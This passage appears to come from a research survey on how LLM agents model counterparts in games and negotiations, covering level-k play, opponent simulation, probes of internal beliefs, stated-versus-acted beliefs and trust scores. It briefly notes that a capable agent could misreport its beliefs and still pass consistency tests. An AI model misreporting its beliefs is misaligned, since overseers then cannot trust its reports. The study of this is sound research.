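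*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) uses a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and one who asks for exactly 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70. A level-1 player expects the other to ask for 70, so it asks for 68 and expects 92 in total. A level-2 player expects the other to ask for 68, so it asks for 66 and expects 90. The aim is to reason exactly one level deeper than the other player, because the level-2 player's 66 earns no bonus against a level-0 player.

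In bargaining it can be impossible to tell how deeply a counterpart is reasoning. Suppose two parties each claim some of ten items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than ten. If a level-0 party would claim six, then a level-1 party expects that and claims four, and a level-2 party expects four and claims six. A claim of six could therefore come from a party that hasn't considered its counterpart at all or from one reasoning at level 2. Zhang and Sarkar avoid this ambiguity by designing their four games so that each level up to at least the ninth has its own action.

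Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro played against counterparts from level 0 to level 9. When the prompt described the counterpart's level, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in only 41% to 54%, mostly because it miscounted how many best responses it needed to work out and stopped one short. The best responses it did work out were correct.

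A second test replaced the description with 30 of the counterpart's past moves, so the models had to infer the level themselves. They were still right in 80% to 91% of trials in the game with the bonuses, but every model scored under 3% in the Nash demand game, which is closer to bargaining. In that game, each player demands between 1 and 20, and both get what they ask for if the total is no more than 20. If the total is higher, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of that demand and the other gets nothing.

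The scoring may partly explain this apparent collapse in prediction. The past moves included random variation. Even with the least variation Zhang and Sarkar used, their formula implies that a level-1 counterpart demands 19 about 41% of the time and 18 about 24% of the time, with lower demands making up nearly all the rest. Only 18, the best response to 19, counts as correct. Yet against this mixture, demanding 18 earns 5.9 on average and demanding 15 earns 10.5, so a model that responded sensibly to the moves it saw would have scored zero. The problem hardly arises in the game with the bonuses, where a level-1 counterpart demands 68 about 96% of the time.

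All four models were right more often when their written reasoning mentioned what the counterpart expected them to do. Qwen, for instance, was right in 30% of those trials and 12% of the others. Second-order reasoning may help, or the models may have reasoned this way more often when the pattern was already clear.

Sohail and colleagues tested whether agents adjust their depth of reasoning to the counterpart. They had GPT-5 play 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against programs of level 0, 1 or 2, with the moves labelled by neutral letters instead of their usual names. GPT-5 outscored the human participants at every level. As the programs became more sophisticated, GPT-5's scores rose slightly, people's fell slightly, and DeepSeek's fell sharply.

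A statistical model then estimated, from each player's moves, what level of reasoning that player attributed to the program. In rounds with a clear estimate, GPT-5 most often played one level above the program, whichever program it faced. People did so reliably only against the simplest program. By contrast, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes agents that keep one level for the whole game.

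This is good evidence that GPT-5 can find the right depth against a consistent counterpart. It does not show that GPT-5 would notice a counterpart changing its approach, because GPT-5 played only one program in each session. The beliefs are reconstructed from moves, and about 45% of rounds across the players gave no clear estimate. GPT-5 did not score significantly higher in sessions where it matched the program's level more often.

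### Keeping several hypotheses

Many counterparts follow a simple rule, such as making a small concession after every refusal. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) introduced an agent that writes down several possible rules in plain language and relies on those that best predict the counterpart's moves. *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) describes this procedure and proposes a successor, Reflective Hypothetical Mind.

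The agent starts from the record of past rounds, and its language model suggests rules that would explain them. In each round, the three rules with the highest scores each predict the counterpart's next move. After the move, each rule's score $V$ changes as follows:

$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent uses a rule once its score reaches 0.7. If several rules qualify, the agent takes a vote among their predictions, and if none does, it uses the newest rule.

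A rule that starts at 0 and predicts correctly four times in a row scores 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, so the agent trusts it only after four rounds. One mistake then lowers the score to 0.23, and even a rule with a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.4 after one mistake. These large drops let the agent react quickly when a counterpart changes its strategy, but they work badly when the counterpart's behaviour is partly random. If a buyer accepts 70 with probability 0.7, the rule "the buyer accepts 70" is the best available prediction, yet its score will average only about 0.4.

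The agent can also predict well and still play badly. Liu, Zhang and Wen tested it in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 6 points for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the agent's last move, the original Hypothetical Minds agent defected for the 10 points and then remained in mutual defection. Over ten rounds against ordinary tit-for-tat, constant defection scores 28 and constant cooperation scores 60. The agent needed to predict how its own move would change the counterpart's later moves. Predicting the next move more accurately would not have helped, because defection scores more in the current round whatever the counterpart does.

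Reflective Hypothetical Mind adds a review after each round. It scores a possible strategy $\pi$ by combining its expected payoff with its regret:

$$U(\pi) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[u(\pi)] - \lambda\,\text{Regret}(\pi)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the weight on regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned with a different move if the counterpart's move had stayed the same. The agent keeps a strategy while it brings steady gains. Otherwise, it tries another or has the language model suggest a new one.

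In the trials, this agent returned from mutual defection to cooperation with tit-for-tat. Liu, Zhang and Wen attribute this to the review, but the regret formula can't be the reason. The agent's regret is 4 when both players cooperate, because it gets 6 and could have had 10, but its regret is always zero when it defects. The other part of the score, the expected payoff in the current round, also favours defection. The recovery more likely came from dropping a strategy that no longer gave good payoffs, or from the language model's own reasoning about the earlier rounds.

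All these agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the results are averages of only five runs. The reflective agent earned the most against tit-for-tat and against a program that always defects. But GPT-4o given only the game history did best against grim trigger and against two other language model agents. Explicit hypotheses helped more in a coordination game, where both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. In that game, an agent that correctly predicts the next move knows which option to choose.

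### Simulating the counterpart

A forecast of one reply may not be enough for a negotiating agent, which needs to know how the whole conversation might go. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the agent rehearse with a language model that imitates the counterpart. Their method adapts fictitious play, in which a player counts how often its counterpart has made each move and plays the best response to those frequencies. The imitation replaces counting, which doesn't work for messages because they rarely repeat word for word.

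Before each turn, the agent generates five strategies and drafts a message for each. A separate model reads the transcripts of earlier negotiations with the same counterpart, summarises the counterpart's behaviour and takes its role. The agent and this model then simulate the rest of the negotiation from each of the five messages. The agent sends the message that led to the highest simulated payoff.

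In the main test, a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 negotiated repeatedly, with up to ten turns per negotiation. The counterpart was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also remembered the earlier negotiations. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the method with two others that need less computation and also choose among five candidate messages. In one, a model reads the history and picks the most promising message without simulating any conversations. In the other, the agent imagines both sides of every conversation within a single reply. The table shows each method's gain over the same model answering directly. The paper doesn't state the unit, so the gains are useful only for comparing the methods.

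| Model and role | Picks without simulating | Imagines both sides in one reply | Uses a separate stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | 0.68 | 0.04 | 3.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | 2.06 | 1.36 | 2.80 |
| Qwen3, buyer | 4.06 | 2.58 | 10.04 |
| Qwen3, seller | 18.10 | 11.12 | 18.54 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | −1.82 | 0.30 | 4.80 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | 10.64 | 5.28 | 14.74 |

The stand-in did best in every row, but its margin varied widely. For Qwen3 as the seller, picking a message without simulating did almost as well, so nearly all the gain came from having several messages to choose from. Simulation made a clearer difference for buyers. In a second game, where agents traded resources, simulation also gave the best result in all but one case.

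Errors in simulating the counterpart build up over the conversation. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the error in an estimated payoff is at most the sum of the errors at each of the counterpart's remaining turns. If the simulated probability of any reply, or group of replies, is off by up to 0.05 at each of five turns, the estimated payoff could be off by as much as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

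The stand-in is also instructed to assume the best outcome for the agent when the counterpart's response is uncertain. This makes the agent more likely to try offers it might otherwise dismiss, and any refusal is added to the history, which improves later simulations. In the opening example, this optimism could easily turn a true acceptance rate of 0.4 into an estimate of 0.7. A seller may make up the loss from that mistake over twenty meetings with the same buyer, but can't if they meet only once.

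Running too few simulations can undo the benefit even when the stand-in is perfect. Suppose the seller in the example simulates each price once, using the correct acceptance probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and picks the price that earned the most profit in simulation. One time in five, the simulated buyer accepts 80, so the seller asks for 80. Across all outcomes, the seller's average profit is about 17.6, slightly less than the 18 it would get by always asking for 60.

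Each simulation also stops when the current negotiation ends. If a harsh offer wins a good price today but makes the buyer tougher next month, the simulation includes only the good price.

### Why prediction can raise or lower cooperation

Better prediction does not necessarily make agents more cooperative. CoopEval's repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, lasts five rounds on average. In each round, both players get 2 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. An agent's expected total therefore depends on its counterpart's strategy.

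| Counterpart's strategy | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 7 |
| Always cooperates | 10 | 15 |
| Always defects | 0 | 5 |

An agent that recognises that its counterpart is playing tit-for-tat has a reason to cooperate. If it learns that the counterpart always cooperates, it can gain by defecting, and if the counterpart always defects, it gains nothing by cooperating. The effect of a better forecast therefore depends on what the agent believed before and on who it is facing.

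In *Theory of Mind in Prisoner's Dilemma with Small LLMs*, Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf measured the effect of asking models for a forecast. They tested six small models from 2024 or earlier in ten-round games. All six played simple programs such as tit-for-tat, and the three smallest also played each other.

| Model | Cooperation without the request | Cooperation with the request | Correct predictions |
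|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.9% | 7.8% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 66.2% | 48.5% | 81% |
| Falcon 3 3B | 90.3% | 0.0% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 54.3% | 79% |
| Qwen2 7B | 68.9% | 73.7% | 63% |
| Falcon 7B | 51.4% | 57.4% | 79% |

Gunal and colleagues conclude that the request can sharply reduce cooperation in the Llama and Falcon families, while Qwen models tend to stay trusting. In their figures, size seems to matter at least as much as family. Cooperation fell in the three smallest models, including Qwen, and rose in two of the three larger ones, including Falcon. But the two groups faced different counterparts, so size may not be the cause either.

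The accuracy figures overstate how well the model predicts its counterparts' moves. Llama 3.2 3B predicted defection 97% of the time and was right in 68% of rounds, but its counterparts defected in about 67% of rounds, so predicting defection every time would have been almost as accurate. Llama probably caused some of those defections itself. When an agent defects first because it expects defection, counterparts playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger defect in return, which makes its prediction correct.

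Qwen 2.5 3B predicted its counterparts' moves correctly 81% of the time. They defected in about half of the rounds, so always guessing the same move would have been right only about half the time. Yet when the prompt asked for a forecast, Qwen scored the lowest of the three smallest models, with 2,058 points compared with 2,210 for Llama and 2,228 for Falcon. It kept cooperating more than the other two in a tournament where its counterparts had become much less cooperative.

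The prompt may also have limited the value of the forecasts. The agent had to list its own move first and its predicted move second, without writing any reasoning. Because a language model writes its answer in order, the agent had committed to a move before it stated a prediction. The prompt also covered only the coming round, in which defection scores higher whatever the counterpart does. To find a reason to cooperate, the agent would have to predict how its counterpart will respond to a defection in the following round.

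## Whether agents act on their beliefs about others

A seller can predict a buyer's replies correctly and still ask for the wrong price. In the earlier pricing example, the seller expected to earn 21 by asking for 70 and 18 by asking for 60, so asking for 60 would reduce its expected earnings by 3.

That loss is an example of the belief–action gap, the payoff an agent misses because it doesn't act as well as its own beliefs would allow. If $\hat{b}$ is the agent's belief about its counterpart and $U$ is the expected payoff against the counterpart's real behaviour, the gap is

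$$G = U\left(BR(\hat{b})\right) - U(\text{the agent's own play})$$

where $BR(\hat{b})$ is the best response to the belief. $G$ can be negative if the belief is badly wrong, because the agent would then do worse by following it.

An agent can also lose money because it forms the wrong belief from what it has seen. The final deal alone isn't enough to distinguish this from a failure to act on a correct belief, so the belief has to be measured separately.

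### Measuring a belief

The easiest way to find out what an agent believes about its counterpart is to ask it. This works with any model, including those available only through a company's interface. But the process that produces the answer may have little to do with the process that chooses the action. In Li and colleagues' mirror test, such answers also shifted with the agent's own stake. Asking can change the action too. Some of Sohail and colleagues' models earned more when they had to predict the counterpart's move, even though their predictions were no better than chance. An experimenter can avoid this by asking in a separate conversation, but then has to assume that the agent would hold the same belief in both.

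An experimenter who knows the payoffs can instead infer the beliefs that would justify the agent's choices, though usually only as a range of probabilities. If the seller above asks for 70, it must put the probability that the buyer accepts at 0.6 or more. The method also assumes that the agent tries to maximise its payoff. A seller that asks for 60 may think 70 is too risky, or it may simply prefer to close a deal.

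Researchers can also read the belief from the model's internal activations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict something the prompt doesn't state, such as how often an opponent picks each move. If the probe works on new games, the hidden state contains that information, though the model may not use it. Probes require access to the model's internals, which most commercial developers don't give. Training one also requires the true answers, so the method suits games better than open-ended negotiations.

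### What the probes found

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared probes with stated beliefs in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game. In the simplest, a model repeatedly chose between actions A and B against an opponent that picked each with a fixed probability. In a small version of poker, the model had to bet without seeing the other players' cards. In The Chameleon, players give one-word clues to a secret word, but one player, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to bluff.

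The probes read the hidden state just before the model chose its action. They were more accurate than the model's own answers for four of the five hidden facts, including the opponent's strategy, an opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't train a probe for it in the usual way, so they used a cruder method.

This comparison favours the probe, which learned from thousands of games labelled with the right answers, while the model had no such training. To check how much the probe was working out for itself, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of formula on the raw facts in Llama's prompt. Estimating the opponent's strategy takes little more than counting past moves, and the new formula did it nearly as well as the probe. But it did no better than chance at telling which of two types the opponent belonged to,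 so Llama must have done some of that inference itself.

The models' internal beliefs were less reliable when the inference took more steps. When the two types differed only in how often they played A, probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. When each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.

The beliefs also responded less to new evidence as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues correlated each change in a model's belief with the change that Bayes' rule required. For internal beliefs in the repeated games, the correlation had fallen below half its starting value by round 10. Late in a negotiation, an agent with this weakness might be slow to notice that its counterpart had become less flexible.

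All these probes targeted an opponent's strategy or hidden information. They don't show whether a model also represents what the opponent believes about the model, which would require second-order theory of mind.

### Best responses in matrix games

Sobotka and colleagues then calculated the payoff each model would have received by playing the best response to the belief its probe had decoded. In about 95% of 1,000 games with payoffs drawn at random between 0 and 10, the best response would have given a higher payoff than the model's own play.

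The 95% figure sounds worse than it is, because it mostly measures how often the probe pointed to the right action. The calculation treats the model's own play as a mixture of A and B, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Any mixture earns less than always choosing the better action, so the best response earns more whenever it picks the right action, even if the gain is tiny.

Llama's play was only 34.4% of the way from random choice to perfect play. Acting on its decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they counted only each model's most likely action.

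Some of this loss is unrelated to beliefs about the opponent. In half of all two-action games with random payoffs, one of a player's actions is better whatever the opponent does. In one of the prompts that Sobotka and colleagues print, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 and action A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so a model should choose B whatever it believes about its opponent.

Llama also favoured the letter A. When the best response was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when the best response was B, its probability was much lower and varied widely. Llama still favoured A when Sobotka and colleagues swapped the labels. The models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not compare the payoffs in writing first.

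Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the decoded belief affects the model's action by adding the probe's weights to the hidden state, to push it towards a different belief about the opponent. In the repeated games, this brought the model's choices closer to how it would play against such an opponent in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The belief therefore has some influence, but the weak effect is hard to interpret because the model may rely mainly on another representation of the same fact. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt affected the choices more strongly but didn't reliably raise the payoffs.

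Sobotka and colleagues couldn't probe GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model from March 2026, so they used its stated beliefs. The best response to those beliefs would have earned a higher payoff than the model's actual play in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. They conclude that the gap between the model's beliefs and its actions nearly disappears in the simplest games but returns in slightly larger ones.

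Part of that increase probably comes from the games themselves. When both players have two actions, one game in two has an action that is best whatever the opponent does. With three actions each, only one game in nine does, so the agent needs its belief about the opponent much more often. If all of GPT-5.4 mini's losses came from games where the belief mattered, it lost in 17% of those games with two actions and about 32% with three. The third action still seems to make the problem worse, but the effect is smaller than in the original figures.

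### Checking stated beliefs against choices

Calculating an agent's best response requires knowing its payoffs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops two tests of stated beliefs that don't require knowing what the agent is trying to maximise. The paper applies them to medical diagnosis, where the hidden fact is whether a patient has a condition, but they would also work for many beliefs about a counterpart.

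One test asks whether the stated probability contains everything the agent knows that bears on its choice. Suppose a buyer says in 100 cases that a supplier has a 60% chance of holding spare stock, and the supplier turns out to have it in 60 of them. The buyer bargains hard in 50 of these cases and gently in the other 50. If the supplier had spare stock in 40 of the hard cases and only 20 of the gentle ones, the buyer's behaviour reflected something that its stated probability left out. The condition for passing is

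$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

which means that once we know the stated probability $p$, the action $a$ tells us nothing more about the truth $\theta$.

The other test asks whether choices move with the stated belief. If the buyer's stated probability of spare stock rises from 40% to 70%, it should not bargain hard less often. With several actions, Yamin and colleagues require that for any two stated probabilities $p < p'$,

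$$\sum_a q_a(p)\, d_a \le \sum_a q_a(p')\, d_a$$

Here $q_a(p)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ when it states $p$, and $d_a$ is how much more that action is worth if the fact is true than if it is false. The agent passes if the condition holds for some values of $d_a$ that are not all equal.

Yamin and colleagues ran both tests on four diagnostic tasks with DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, so each model's decisions contained some information that its stated probability did not.

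Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but only by about 5% for the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning. Only Llama 4 Scout clearly failed the second test, and only on fever cases. Passing both tests would not prove that a stated belief is sincere, because a sufficiently capable agent could misreport its beliefs and pass.

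In their level-k games, Zhang and Sarkar also checked the beliefs that the four models stated in their written reasoning. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the reasoning without seeing the player's own move and extracted the move the player expected from its counterpart. Zhang and Sarkar could then check whether the player's own move was a best response to the expected one, which they call best-response consistency.

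When the prompt described how deeply the counterpart reasoned, the models' moves fitted their expectations at almost every level. This held even when Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped one level short. When the models had to infer the level from past moves with little randomness, their moves still fitted their expectations except at the lowest and highest levels. When the past moves were more random, the models' moves didn't fit their expectations at any level.

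The mismatch at the highest level looks like a failure to act on a correct belief. In the game with the 24-point bonus for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player, a level-9 counterpart usually asks for 52. The models predicted that request almost exactly, but in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70 instead of 50.

But asking for 50 earns more than asking for 70 only if the counterpart asks for 52 at least 83% of the time. Zhang and Sarkar's formula puts that probability at about 76%, so asking for 50 earns about 68 on average, compared with 70 for asking for 70. The models may have chosen 70 for a poor reason, but it was the better choice. If an experimenter records only the move a model expects, and not how uncertain the model is, a sensible action can look like a mistake.

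The mismatch at the lowest level is harder to justify, because the models correctly identified that their counterpart wasn't reasoning about them at all, but still reasoned several steps too far in response.

### Bargaining over a car

In a matrix game, an agent chooses from a short list of actions. In a negotiation, it has to decide over many turns what to give up and what to demand in return if it is to benefit from knowing its counterpart's priorities. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested this with two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiating the sale of a car.

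The contract had ten terms: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each agent had its own randomly drawn weights for them. Cosentino and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 was the agent's walk-away point and 1 was its ideal deal.

Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, in which neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller or both could see a list of the other's priorities. The list sorted the terms into critical, important and flexible, and came with advice on how to exploit it, such as demanding something in return for every concession and leaving the counterpart just enough to accept. They then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

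| Who saw the other's priorities | Qwen3 buyer | Qwen3 seller | DeepSeek-R1 buyer | DeepSeek-R1 seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 0.640 | 0.411 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 0.627 | 0.448 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 0.710 | 0.395 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 0.681 | 0.440 |

With both models, showing the seller the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's payoff by about 0.07. The seller's payoff fell slightly, but the drop is small enough to be chance.

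The buyer's gain with Qwen3 is also less certain, because these averages seem to cover only completed deals. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22% when only the seller was informed. If we count failed negotiations as 0, the buyer's average barely changes (0.57 and 0.56), while the seller's drops from 0.39 to 0.31. With DeepSeek-R1, the failure rate hardly changed and the buyer still gained on this measure. The seller doesn't benefit from its information on either measure.

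The informed agents took in the list they were given. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract every claim about the counterpart from the agents' written reasoning. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of the informed buyers' claims correctly named one of the seller's five main priorities and its direction. This is weak evidence that the agents can infer a seller's priorities, since the answers were in the prompt. Before making an offer, one buyer noted that the seller cared little about the trade-in or down payment, "so those are areas I can push on".

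### Concessions without compensation

Cosentino and colleagues used two measures to find out what the agents did with this knowledge. The first, concession toward the counterpart, is how far an agent's new offer moves in the directions it believes the other side wants:

$$c = \sum_f \max(0,\ d_f \Delta_f)$$

The sum covers the terms that the agent mentions when it reasons about its counterpart. For each term $f$, $d_f$ is 1 if the agent thinks the counterpart wants more of it and −1 if less, and $\Delta_f$ is the change from the agent's previous offer. The second measure, own gain, is how far the same offer moves on the agent's own top $K$ priorities:

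$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the agent's weight on term $k$.

Suppose a seller believes the buyer wants a lower price and faster delivery. The seller cuts the price by 0.2 of its range and the delivery time by 0.1, so its concession is 0.3. The seller's top two priorities are a high price and a low trade-in value. If it leaves the trade-in value alone, its gain is (−0.2 + 0)/2 = −0.1. If it also lowers the trade-in value by 0.4 of the range, its gain is (−0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.1, so it has gained something in return for its concession.

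Qwen3 agents typically gained almost nothing, or lost value, when they made concessions. When only one side was informed of the other's priorities, the informed side got the least in return for its concessions. Sellers tended to offer what they thought the buyer wanted, while buyers tended to hold back what they thought the seller wanted. A seller given a list of the buyer's priorities therefore had a more accurate guide to what to concede.

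The sellers conceded a lot this way. When the two sides preferred different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. These features made up more than half of the buyer's payoff, and price only 17%. Sellers got little or no extra money for giving way on the model or interior. On average, the final price differed by less than $1,000 from deals where the buyer had given way.

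Own gain covers only changes in the agent's own offer, so it misses the other side's concessions. If a seller cuts its price and the buyer responds by accepting a later delivery, the measure records a concession by the seller with no gain. The final deals are better evidence because they include whatever each side received in return.

### Opening prices and forced trades

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Opening offers affect most haggling, so the weak link between the agents' priorities and the final price is the more revealing result. If the seller cares a lot about price and the buyer cares little, both can gain from a high price with better terms for the buyer on other issues. Agents that mainly adjust the first number they see will miss that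 trade even if they know each other's priorities.

Cosentino and colleagues then tried to force the agents to trade concessions. Before each offer, a template required the agent to name a term to concede and a term to demand, then combine them into a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". With two informed Qwen3 agents, the average distance from the Pareto frontier hardly changed (0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it), and the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gain in efficiency either.

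In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller replied with a package that added accessories but put the trade-in back at $5,000. Each proposal made sense as a trade, but the seller's reply refused the higher trade-in value the buyer had just asked for. The problem was that the template made the agents plan one offer, when they needed to plan what to do after the other side replied.

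Whenever one agent used the template, the other did too, so the experiment can't show whether an agent with the template would do better against one without it. That comparison would test more directly whether the template helps an agent exploit what it knows.

### Why knowledge goes unused

One explanation is that the models act on beliefs other than the ones they state. This fits the probes that were more accurate than the models' answers, and the diagnoses that contained information missing from the stated probabilities. It doesn't fit the car negotiations very well, because the sellers' offers moved towards what they said the buyer wanted, and Qwen3 buyers' offers moved away from what they said the seller wanted. Their stated beliefs apparently influenced their offers, but the sellers used them to please the buyer.

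That suggests the models tend to be accommodating, at least as sellers, and DeepSeek-R1 was accommodating as a buyer too. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling both sides that making a deal was important and that any deal above their walk-away value was better than none. But it also told them not to give things away for free, and Qwen3 buyers with the same instructions were less accommodating. Perhaps the models have learned from their training text that sellers should satisfy customers. Cosentino and colleagues could test both explanations by replacing "buyer" and "seller" with neutral labels and removing the encouragement to agree.

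A third possibility is that the planning is too hard. This would explain why GPT-5.4 mini had more trouble when there was a third action, and why planning one trade at a time didn't help in the car negotiations. The explanation is less convincing for two-action games, where the agent only has to compare two expected payoffs. The open models failed even there, though they had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

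In the car negotiations, accommodation seems the better explanation. When both Qwen3 agents knew each other's priorities, their deals were on average 0.053 from the Pareto frontier, compared with 0.084 when neither did. They could evidently use the information to increase the total value. An agent can do this by giving the other side what it wants when the concession matters little to the agent itself, but it has to ask for something in return to keep a share of the gain.

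In Sobotka and colleagues' games, the stronger models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, usually stated more accurate beliefs and showed little of the letter bias. Among the commercial models, the study compared payoffs with best responses only for GPT-5.4 mini, so it is unknown how close the other two came to best-response payoffs.

In the car experiment, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 sellers gained nothing from knowing the buyer's priorities, even though they reasoned in writing before every offer. Both models are from 2025, so the experiment needs repeating with newer ones to find out whether they make better use of what they know about the buyer.

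## Trust scores carried from one negotiation to the next

A buyer that orders from the same supplier every month can judge it by their past deals as well as the current conversation. For a language model agent to use that history, its designer has to store some of it between sessions. The most compact record is a trust score, a number that the agent updates after each deal and reads before the next.

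A trust score doesn't include the reasons for it, so a buyer who sees a score of 0.4 can't tell whether the supplier delivered late, lied about its stock or just bargained hard.

### The beta reputation system

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to calculate such a score for online markets, where legal action often costs more than the purchase is worth. The system counts good experiences with a party, $R$, and bad ones, $S$:

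$$\text{trust} = \frac{R+1}{R+S+2}$$

The formula works as if every party started with one good and one bad experience. A stranger therefore scores 0.5, and a single good experience raises the score to 0.67 instead of 1. Seven good experiences and one bad one give 0.8. The name comes from the beta distribution, a curve that shows how probable each possible rate of good behaviour is, given the counts. The score is the mean of that distribution.

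Jøsang and Ismail designed the system to pool feedback from many users, but it works in the same way for one agent's own experience. They also discount old evidence, because a party may change its behaviour. Before adding the new counts $r$ and $s$, the system multiplies the old totals by a forgetting factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R \leftarrow \gamma R + r \qquad S \leftarrow \gamma S + s$$

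*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) adapted this for language model agents, with $\gamma = 0.9$. After each negotiation, the model reads the public record and counts the good and bad things each counterpart did. Ordinary code then updates the score, after dividing both counts by their sum so that each negotiation adds exactly one unit of evidence.

For example, a buyer notes one good and three bad observations about a supplier. The normalised counts are 0.25 and 0.75, so the supplier's score falls from 0.5 to

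$$\frac{0.25+1}{0.25+0.75+2} = \frac{1.25}{3} \approx 0.42$$

If the supplier does the same in the next negotiation, $R$ becomes $0.9 \times 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.475$ and $S$ becomes $0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.425$. The score is now

$$\frac{1.475}{3.9} \approx 0.38$$

If this goes on, the score approaches 0.29. It never falls to 0.25, because forgetting keeps the total evidence below 10 units and the two imaginary experiences always count.

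Normalising stops one long, eventful negotiation from outweighing several short ones. But it also means that a negotiation with one bad observation and no good ones counts as much against the supplier as a negotiation with ten bad ones. Jøsang and Ismail suggested giving more weight to valuable transactions, which makes it harder to earn a good score on small orders and then cheat on a large one. They mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805, two of whom had good ratings, partly from earlier honest sales.

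### How much evidence is behind a score

A score of 0.5 may mean that the buyer knows nothing about a supplier, or that it knows the supplier well and finds it unreliable half the time. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) separates these cases by adding a measure of confidence. Its agents compute the score by applying the same formula to the contracts a counterpart has kept and broken. Confidence is the probability that the counterpart's true rate of keeping contracts lies within a chosen margin of that score.

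With a margin of 0.2, a stranger has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of only 0.4, because every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the range from 0.3 to 0.7 covers 40% of that span. A supplier that has kept 10 contracts and broken 10 also scores 0.5, but with a confidence of about 0.95. When confidence is too low, the agent turns to reputation by asking others about the supplier.

*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) calculates trust as a weighted average of past ratings between −1 and 1, with more weight on recent ones. An agent keeps separate ratings for price, quality and delivery, so it can trust a supplier's prices without trusting its delivery dates. Each average has a reliability value, which is lower if there are few ratings or if they vary a lot. A supplier that alternates between perfect and terrible deliveries averages about 0, the same as one that is always mediocre,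 but the erratic supplier's average is only about half as reliable.

In Sarker and colleagues' experiment, the code stores $R$ and $S$ but shows the agents only the score. This does little harm there, because all the parties have met equally often. It would matter much more in a market where an agent meets some parties once and others fifty times.

### A negotiation with a hidden saboteur

Language models can often tell from experience which of several partners is the most reliable. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested this on question answering, with four peers to choose from. On an easier set of questions, most models picked the most reliable peer more than 90% of the time. On a much harder set, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash did so more than 85% of the time. Two small Qwen 3 models did so only 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

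Judging a negotiator is harder than judging an answer to a test question, which is right or wrong. A refusal may come from a saboteur or from an honest party that wants better terms. Sarker and colleagues built a framework called TASMAN to test whether agents can tell the two apart and whether doing so helps them reach agreements.

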